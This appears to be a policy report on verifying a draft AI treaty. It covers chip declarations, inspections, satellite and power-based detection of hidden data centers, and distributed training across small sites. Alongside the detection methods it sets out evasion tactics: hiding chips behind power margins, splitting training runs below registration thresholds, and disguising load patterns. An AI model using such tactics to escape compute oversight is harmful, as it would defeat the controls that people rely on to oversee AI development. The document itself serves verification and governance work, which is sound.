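Declarations under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover each site's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would not cover power capacity or building plans, although inspectors could measure power use once inside. Adding both would take little effort, because nobody can build a data center without them. There is also a precedent in START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates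 and site diagrams for their weapons.

In a colocation data center, one company runs the building and its customers bring their own servers, so the operator may not know which chips are inside. A declaration for such a site therefore needs a report from the operator on the rooms and power each customer uses, and a report from each customer on its chips. If a customer drew 5 megawatts but declared only 500 H100s, which need well under 1 megawatt, the two reports would be inconsistent.

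### Where the draft treaty draws the line

Under the draft treaty, a site must be declared if it holds more than 16 H100e, a unit the draft defines by 16-bit speed. Chips count together if they are in the same building, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore exceed the threshold even if no cable connects them.

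A cluster also counts if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, as much as 16 H100s. This rule catches clusters of chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20s have only about twice the computing speed of a single H100, but their 1,344 gigabytes of memory put them over the limit. Scher and colleagues added this rule to make it harder to split a forbidden training run among clusters that are each too small to declare.

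They chose 16 partly to match the treaty's limits on training. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which the treaty bans it. They also considered how small a cluster anyone could find. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

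The treaty therefore requires declarations from many sites that inspectors would struggle to find themselves. The declarations are still useful because honest owners will declare their small clusters, leaving fewer unexplained ones to investigate. But a verifier should expect a list of 50-chip clusters to be much less complete than a list of 50,000-chip ones. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could make it move its chips into fewer buildings. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

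### How many data centers report when the law asks

No government collects chip declarations like these, but the EU has a similar requirement for energy. Since 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report on their energy use each year. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so the threshold corresponds to about 400 H100s.

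The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35%, reported in the first round. The 2,199 include sites too small to be required to report, so 35% is not the compliance rate. Of the 770 that reported, only 608 gave a capacity above the 500-kilowatt threshold. The compliance rate would be 28% if all 2,199 sites were above the threshold, and about 55% if half were. Nobody can calculate the true rate, because no member state could supply a full count of its data centers.

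Reporting varied widely between countries. Germany, which has a national law with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, had reports from 73% of its estimated sites. In Sweden the figure was 7%, and six countries provided no usable figures. Much of the non-reporting was innocent, because the scheme was new, some operators had technical trouble with the website, and many colocation operators did not have their customers' data.

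The reports that did arrive were often wrong. The study judged 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable. Some sites entered figures implying that their equipment ran at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year. These were presumably mistakes with units, since a site gains nothing by reporting an impossible figure, but an inspector looking for hidden chips would have to investigate such errors before reaching any suspicious cases.

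The second round was not much better. According to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), 104 data centers in the Netherlands reported, while estimates of the total ranged from 184 to 289. About a quarter of those that reported, with almost half of the reported floor space, left out their energy use. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the round across the EU. Owners would probably worry more if they had to declare their chips.

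Weak enforcement may be part of the explanation. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* mentions no known consequences for operators who don't report. Similarly, fewer than a third of companies replied when a Texas state agency asked data centers about their water use, according to Martinez (2026) in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*.

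Even if every data center complied fully with the EU scheme, a verifier would not get a chip count. The industry association EUDCA's guide, *Energy Efficiency Directive*, lists 31 data points covering the site, energy and water use, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. According to the Commission's study, the measure of server capacity may have been too vague to capture GPU servers. The EU's next steps are also about energy. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed an efficiency rating in September 2026 and plans to propose minimum standards in 2027.

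### American plans for reporting

The United States came closer to collecting the right information. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed or 50,000 at 8-bit speed. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the rule was final. There is therefore no US response rate to compare with Europe's. The threshold would also have missed the 20,000 H100s needed for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP.

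Current US plans for data-center reporting concern electricity. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) started voluntary pilot surveys in three regions, where EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centers. In November it proposed an annual national survey of sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, and it expects about 1,400 responses a year. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) had earlier described the agency as moving towards a compulsory survey, but Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) points out that the November notice does not say whether companies must answer.

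The survey would be of little direct use to a verifier, because EIA would publish only totals and the law restricts individual answers to statistical use. A register of large electricity users may help more. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, federal regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to report customers that use at least 50 megawatts, including in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Because the utility files the report, an owner cannot hide a site just by failing to report it.

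| Reporting duty | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 H100e | 16 | Proposal |
| EU energy reports | 500 kW of computing equipment | 400 | In force |
| US energy survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | 800 | Proposal |
| US large-load register | 50 MW | 33,000–40,000, depending on cooling | Approved |
| 2023 executive order | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | Revoked |

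None of the best-known AI laws requires a hardware inventory. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computing they used for training, but not to list their chips or the chips' locations. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), written for a separate proposal on cloud computing, describes the Act as promoting trustworthy AI "without addressing computing". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

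### Searching a declared building for extra chips

Suppose an owner declares the 60,000 H100s in the example above, with 32 to a rack, and has secretly added another 1,000, which fill about 31 racks. If these racks stand among the 1,875 declared ones, inspectors who open a random tenth of all the racks and compare the serial numbers with the declaration have a 96% chance of opening at least one undeclared rack. If the owner has added only one rack, the chance is 10%.

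The racks must stay where they are during the count. Otherwise the owner could wheel undeclared servers into a hall that inspectors have already counted. Inspectors can prevent this by sealing each hall after counting it, or by counting all the halls at the same time.

*Cameras* cover the time between visits. They are best placed at doors and loading bays, where they can record every delivery without filming the owner's work. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain factories without entering the factories. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Cameras would be good at catching a truckload of servers but could more easily miss an employee who carried in a few GPUs at a time.

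*Building plans* help inspectors find rooms that the owner has not shown them. If a building's outside measurements are 120 by 60 metres, each floor covers 7,200 square metres. If the rooms, corridors and walls on the plan add up to only 6,800, inspectors need to see the other 400. At 3 square metres per rack, including the aisles, that space could hold over 4,000 H100s. Those chips would need more than 5 megawatts of power, plus cooling, so inspectors should also check whether any cables or cooling pipes disappear into a wall, which is easiest to do during construction.

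*A power balance* can reveal extra chips without anyone finding the room:

unexplained power = power entering − cooling and other overheads − power used by declared equipment.

Suppose the building draws 100 megawatts and the owner says that this is 1.2 times what its computing equipment uses. The equipment then gets 83.3 megawatts. The 60,000 declared H100s and their servers use 75 megawatts at full load, which leaves 8.3 megawatts, enough for about 6,700 more H100s. But if the true ratio is 1.3, only 1.9 megawatts are unexplained, enough for about 1,500. Inspectors therefore need meters on the cables that feed the server halls, so that they don't have to rely on the owner's figure for cooling.

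Even with those meters, a 1% error could hide about 670 H100s, some 40 times the treaty's threshold. The owner could also run the declared chips at 90% of full power and use the spare 7.5 megawatts to run 6,000 hidden ones. An inspector who assumed that the declared chips were running at full power would miss the hidden chips. To detect them, inspectors could meter the declared racks separately or calculate how much power the declared tasks should use. Baker and colleagues list the second option as still needing research.

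A power balance is good for revealing a hidden hall, but opening racks is better for finding a few extra machines. Neither check covers a generator or second grid connection that inspectors don't know about.

### Iraq, South Africa and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declared sites proves little about undeclared activity. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors regularly checked this material and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider rights to search the country. Using intelligence from governments, inspectors soon uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had not been visiting because Iraq had declared no nuclear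 material there.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium that it had produced over many years without full inspection. To judge whether the declaration was complete, IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to calculate how much it could have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. In March 1993, President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The agency investigated further and concluded later that year that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

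The South African case shows that a complete inventory may not reveal past activities. From the start, South Africa's declaration included the uranium from its weapons but omitted the weapons program. Similarly, a developer could declare every chip it owns and conceal what it used them for last year.

These cases led the IAEA's board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those with no nuclear material. They must also report related research, the manufacture of certain equipment, and their plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can usually get access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They may also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material.

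### What carries over to AI chips

The right to enter every building on a declared site would be just as useful for chip inspections as for nuclear ones. The site of a lawful data center with a large power connection is an obvious place to hide a second data center. Inspectors allowed into only the first would miss it, as the IAEA's inspectors missed undeclared nuclear work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

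Inspectors could also reconstruct past chip stocks from delivery notes, electricity bills, rental invoices and logs of which machine did which job, as the IAEA did for South Africa's past uranium stocks. But South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the inspectors to succeed. A developer still hiding something would edit its logs, so bills and invoices held by other companies would be better evidence.

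Nuclear inspectors can test dust for particles of enriched uranium, which can stay on a wall for years after the equipment has gone. Data-center inspectors have no equivalent test. A room that held 5,000 GPUs last month may contain only bolt holes and oversized cables. If inspectors arrive after the chips have been removed, they may be able to show that the room once had unusual amounts of power and cooling, but not what used them.

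Chips are easier to count than uranium. Uranium in a processing plant is a powder, gas or liquid that inspectors must weigh and sample, and some of it sticks to the pipes, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. Chips are separate items, each with a serial number, so a discrepancy of ten chips in 60,000 can't be a measurement error, though it may be a clerical one.

The number of sites is a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues say the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. EIA's proposed survey would cover about twice as many data centers in the United States alone, even though its threshold is about 50 times higher than the treaty's. Inspectors could not visit all these data centers as often as they visit enrichment plants, so most small sites would get occasional random checks.

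Chips are also ordinary commercial goods. A company with a building full of GPUs may be making films or forecasting the weather, whereas a private company's secret store of enriched uranium would alarm any government. The hardware alone is evidence of wrongdoing only if a rule required its owner to declare it.

### Turning an omission into a breach

North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, shows how such a rule works. The government stated that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two sites suspected of holding undeclared waste, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in non-compliance. The board could make this finding without knowing how much plutonium was missing, because North Korea's account conflicted with the samples and the agency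 could not verify that the declaration was complete.

The same reasoning would apply to chips. Suppose a government discovers a building with 5,000 H100s. Without a duty to declare, the owner can say that the chips serve customers and that nobody asked about them. The government would have to prove what the chips had been computing, which may be impossible if they can't attest. If the owner had signed a complete list and left the building out, the government would only have to show that the building existed and held more than 16 H100e on the date of the list. This is the main value of declarations, even though a dishonest owner can easily leave something out.

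Baker and colleagues note that nuclear verification can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, and that an agreement could also define refusing an inspection as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, an owner with something to hide would be safest turning inspectors away.

The EU's experience shows why honest mistakes need separate treatment. If 1,400 sites filed chip declarations and 5% left out something important by mistake, inspectors would have 70 false declarations from honest owners. A correction period, such as 30 days after the first filing, would remove many of these. After that, the size of the omission would matter, because an owner can plausibly forget a rack but not a building with 5,000 H100s, which would use more than $4 million of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

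Someone must also have the power to act on a breach. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a governing council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it. That rule would suit chips better, since inspectors may have only a few days before an owner empties the building.

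## Searching for large undeclared data centers

Inspectors with the right to visit any building at short notice still need to know which one to visit. Owners can leave sites out of their declarations, so the verifier needs another way to find them. Large sites are the natural place to start because they are harder to hide. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs as much electricity as a city, and hundreds of people have to build, supply and run it.

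### What gives a large site away

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually too big to fit indoors. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse can have the same long, flat roof as a data center, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

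The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much computing the building can hold:

power of the computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which nearly matches the figure in a permit. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

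Construction is easier to see than operation because it changes a large area of land over many months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025, the first building was complete, and coloured smears in an image indicated that its cooling fans were turning. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI could not tell from the images how full the buildings were, so it relied on a report that about 76% of rack space was in use.

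If a verifier first suspects a building in 2027, it can also check archived images from the months before the roof went on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a hall's exposed foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner planned.

*Deliveries and staff* leave evidence on and off the site. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the suppliers' records. For example, a furniture warehouse would not normally order 40 industrial chillers and a large transformer. Parked cars are weaker evidence because on their own they show only that somebody is at work. Epoch AI used them, along with the moving fans, to judge that a second building at Horinger was operating.

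Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, and from an angle. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although according to the Federation of American Scientists the company had permits for only 15. This is good evidence that outsiders can detect undeclared equipment at a site they already know about. Unlike satellites, however, foreign aircraft need a state's permission to fly over its territory.

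Infrared satellites could help identify data centers that are running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes during the day, because the chips and the cooling never stop. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of such images on data centers to future research.

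None of these signs shows what kind of chips a data center contains. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, so inspectors would still have to enter the building. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads, because many large ones look too generic. Imagery is most useful once other evidence has narrowed the search to a county or an industrial park.

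### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what size each method of finding hidden chips stops working. They conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten base this partly on the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need:

| Size of site | Heat to remove | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
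|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar ones |

A site with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of tall towers beside a small building stands out. Still, the country has millions of smaller commercial buildings, and well over 100,000 of them have a cooling tower. An analyst therefore has to judge the towers' size as well as their presence.

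Below this size, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder. At 1,000 H100e the cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary commercial building, and a site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container. Sharper images from aircraft don't solve this problem, because they don't show what a common air conditioner is cooling.

Satellite detection depends on a site's heat and power, so the amount of computing at the 10-megawatt detection limit depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has about 480 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment, while Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, has nearly 1,200. Ten megawatts would support about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2's. If chips keep improving, a building at the detection limit will hold more computing each year.

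Even 10,000 undetected H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months. If *T* is well below 10^26 FLOP, satellites alone cannot support the claim that no unattested chips contributed.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. Their only upper bound comes from the production count, which leaves on the order of a million chips without a known owner. They acknowledge that their treatment of concealment is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may have capabilities missing from open research. No experiment has measured how often a search finds a hidden data center, so the range is best treated as a warning against relying on satellites.

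### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

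Four misses are too few to show that smaller sites are undetectable. If the classifier could recognise half of all sites below 10 megawatts, it would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so 10 is a round number and the classifier's true limit could be 4 megawatts or 9.

Interpreting the perfect score above 10 megawatts also requires the sample size, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. By the same arithmetic as for sampling a registry, a classifier that found all 10 large sites in a random sample could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 26% of large sites. That limit falls to 10% with a sample of 30 and 3% with a sample of 100. A verifier would therefore need about 100 successes without a miss to claim that satellites find 97% of large sites.

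Even with a larger sample, researchers could test a classifier only on data centers whose locations are already known, and these may be easier to recognise than the sites a verifier is looking for. A national search would also produce false alarms. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 sites to rule out. That is manageable with a second round of images and some visits, but a false-alarm rate of 5% would leave them with 50,000.

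The test shows that a program built from public images can recognise many large data centers. A government with better satellites and trained analysts should do at least as well when the owner isn't hiding the site. The test did not measure the detection rate for hidden sites, so a verifier should not assume that rate is 100%.

### How much of the world's AI computing open sources can locate

Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers is a larger test of what outsiders can find. The researchers look for sites in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, then use satellite images and permits to work out each site's size. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the catalog in November 2025 with 13 of the largest US sites. The catalog covered about 15% of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten cited it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates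 that it covered 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. Epoch AI reports that by late November the catalog had grown to 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the estimated share on 3 December was 46%.

That last figure has a 90% range of 30% to 79%, because Epoch AI has to estimate both the capacity of the sites and the world total. This range implies that 21% to 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is missing from the catalog.

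Most of this missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, and most sites in its catalog are in the United States. It generally leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts receive little press coverage, and some local governments don't put permits online. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, which makes them harder to analyse from above. The share rose from 15% to 46% mainly because the researchers kept looking, so a bigger team could presumably raise it further.

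The catalog still omits far too much compute to support any conclusion about hidden sites. If 40 million H100e are running worldwide, it leaves out about 22 million, and a secret site with 100,000 would be less than 0.5% of the omitted amount.

Epoch AI has found data centers in satellite images when it already knew which area to search. The *New York Times* alerted its researchers to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. They then searched images of Madison County for cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. In Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft buildings while studying a nearby Meta site. Even the search for Horinger, in a country that publishes less, began with an official ceremony. A secret program would hold no such ceremony, so the catalog's coverage is a poor guide to the share of secret sites that a search would find.

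A verifier could use the catalog to test declarations. If the catalog listed 20 sites in a country and the government had declared only 18 of them, it would have to explain the other two. If a government omitted sites visible to the public, the verifier would have little reason to trust what it said about other sites.

### Could a large data center be under water?

A data center on the seabed would have no roof or cooling towers for a satellite to see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model in an underwater data center with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. It finds that this is technically possible, but only for a wealthy state willing to accept high costs and long delays in return for secrecy.

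Maintaining such a cluster would be much harder than powering or cooling it. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea power cables can carry, and seawater removes heat well. But when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as cleaning an optical cable or unplugging and reinserting a connector.

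The best-known trial of an underwater data center does not show that a state could avoid these repairs. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a capsule on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule contained no GPUs and drew 240 kilowatts, whereas a 150-megawatt cluster would draw more than 600 times as much power. Microsoft could not repair individual servers without raising the capsule. It ended the project in 2024.

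Once an underwater cluster was running, inspectors would struggle to find it. Teague and colleagues expect its heat to be undetectable at the surface in most coastal waters. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, which would usually place the microphones inside the country's territorial sea, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. An underwater vehicle with sonar could confirm what was there if the treaty allowed it.

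A verifier has a better chance of detecting an undersea data center during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables required. A verifier can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. This would miss a cluster installed before monitoring began, although visits by repair ships might still reveal it. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places, because staff could enter them to make repairs. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it searching on land than at sea.

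For underground sites, Koopmanschap and Barten discuss sensors that detect vibrations from pumps and fans. The sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

### People who would know

People who work in a data center know what it contains, even though the building can look ordinary. Technical papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues note that these lists probably omit many others who could expose a hidden data center, including builders, security guards, suppliers and finance staff. Insider reports have an important advantage over satellite images, because a site that is hard to see may take more people to build.

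*Whistleblower programs.* If 500 people know about a hidden site, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With 50 people, the chance is 22%. The 0.5% figure is invented, and assuming independence favors the verifier, because a state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and the same precautions could silence everyone. Automation may also reduce the number of engineers who need to know about the site, though people would still have to build and maintain it.

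Money and protection could encourage more reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the US financial regulator's program, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The US program shows that rewards can work against companies, but its informants have the protection of their own government. A state may consider it treason to expose its secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect. Rewards could also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation.

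A cooperative government could let the verifier meet employees in private. The meetings would all be the same length, so that the employer could not identify a whistleblower by how long theirs lasted. Meeting every employee would be impractical at a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000. The verifier would also miss the staff of a secret site if the government left them off the list of employees, unless a colleague mentioned them.

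*Interviews* can produce evidence even if nobody intends to reveal anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. If inspectors separately ask ten technicians where a shipment of servers went, technicians who are hiding a site have to agree on a false story and remember its details. People can do this, especially with training, so consistent answers are only weak evidence that there is no undeclared site. Inconsistent answers are more useful, because inspectors can follow them up with delivery records or a visit.

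Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would mostly flag honest people if few employees knew the secret. If 10 of 10,000 employees know about a hidden site, a test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people would flag 8 people who know and 999 who don't. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detection, because governments could abuse it.

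*Intelligence work* has the strongest record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the IAEA appears to learn of suspected undeclared nuclear sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments without the prover's consent. They can also track where specialists work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that tens of thousands of people, at most, have the skills to advance frontier AI while humans still do most of the research. If 40 engineers left a country's leading laboratories within six months and nobody knew where they had gone, an agency would have good reason to investigate.

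The nuclear record includes only sites that were found, so it does not show how many the agencies missed. The same paper predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs that take up much space, and research needs relatively few of them. This difficulty applies less to a site with 100,000 chips than to a small laboratory.

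Intelligence can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but searches afterwards found no stockpiles. Other states may suspect an agency of inventing a tip to embarrass a rival or get inspectors into a sensitive building, and the agency may refuse to reveal its source. A tip is therefore best treated as a reason to inspect an address. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to request a challenge inspection, so there is no record of how a government responds when the inspectors arrive.

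## Searching for training spread over many small sites

Satellites work best on large data centers, but a developer could avoid building one. It could put 16 chips in each of 100 ordinary buildings and connect them over the internet. Slow connections used to rule this out, because chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every batch of data. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which makes the exchanges much rarer:

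1. Each site loads a full copy of the model and takes its own share of the training data.
2. It trains that copy alone for perhaps 20 batches.
3. It works out how far its weights have moved, compresses this update and sends it to the other sites.
4. The sites average all the updates, apply the result to their copies and start the next round.

The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Its developers compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data.

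### What splitting a run costs

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far a developer could get with this method. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wrote the draft treaty, and kept each site below the treaty's limit of 16 H100e. The sites had 100-megabit internet connections and about two years to finish. These were the cheapest ways to reach various amounts of training:

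| Size of run | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s, which have more memory | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1) | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion |

The number of sites rises so steeply because splitting wastes computing. The copies train on different data and diverge, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. This is usually the largest loss, and it grows with the number of copies. Longer gaps between exchanges waste another 2–10%, and compression about 1%. In the 10^26 FLOP run, the losses total about 60% of the chips' work.

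Memory is the other constraint. Each site normally has to hold the whole model, so small sites can train only fairly small models. A developer can compensate by training a small model on far more data than is ideal, or by splitting one copy of the model across sites, which slows training. Even so, the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. The treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per unregistered site, which Rahman recommended, would exclude the GH200 and A100 sites in the table. Rahman estimates that under this limit a developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

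The figures for the largest runs are uncertain because Covenant-72B took only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than the run in the last row, and Rahman based the main losses on experiments with at most 16 copies. The upper rows involve much less guesswork, and they alone show that somebody could break the treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP with two small rooms of chips.

Rahman concludes that distributed training undermines rules that rely on spotting large clusters, but that chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, memory limits and inspections could restore much of their effectiveness. Internet monitoring would not help much, because a site in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP can encrypt its data and needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is less than an average American home connection provides.

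A developer using hidden chips to help an attested run might not need DiLoCo. Sites that generate synthetic training text have no updates to exchange, so the training transcript would not expose them, and they would avoid nearly all the losses in Rahman's simulation. A verifier therefore needs a search that finds chips regardless of what they are computing.

### A small site with its own electricity meter

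Chips draw power whether they are training a model or generating text for one. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring as a way to find existing chips, and Parshall calculates how well it could work for sites just small enough to escape registration. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling raises this to about 26. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so such a site uses about as much power as 20 homes, day and night.

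The site would use too much electricity to go unnoticed on a household's meter. To help find cannabis growers, Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of homes that averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the site would use.

AI chips are harder to find behind a business meter. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so searching by load size alone leaves far too many candidates. The daily pattern is more revealing, because a site full of AI chips stays close to its peak load all the time, while most businesses use much less power at night and average only about half their peak. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six averaged above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

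If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit. The real number could be quite different, because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings and leaves out those between 25 and 50 kilowatts. But even 20,000 visits would be manageable over two years. A developer could imitate a business by switching the chips off at night, but it would then need twice as many chips to finish on time.

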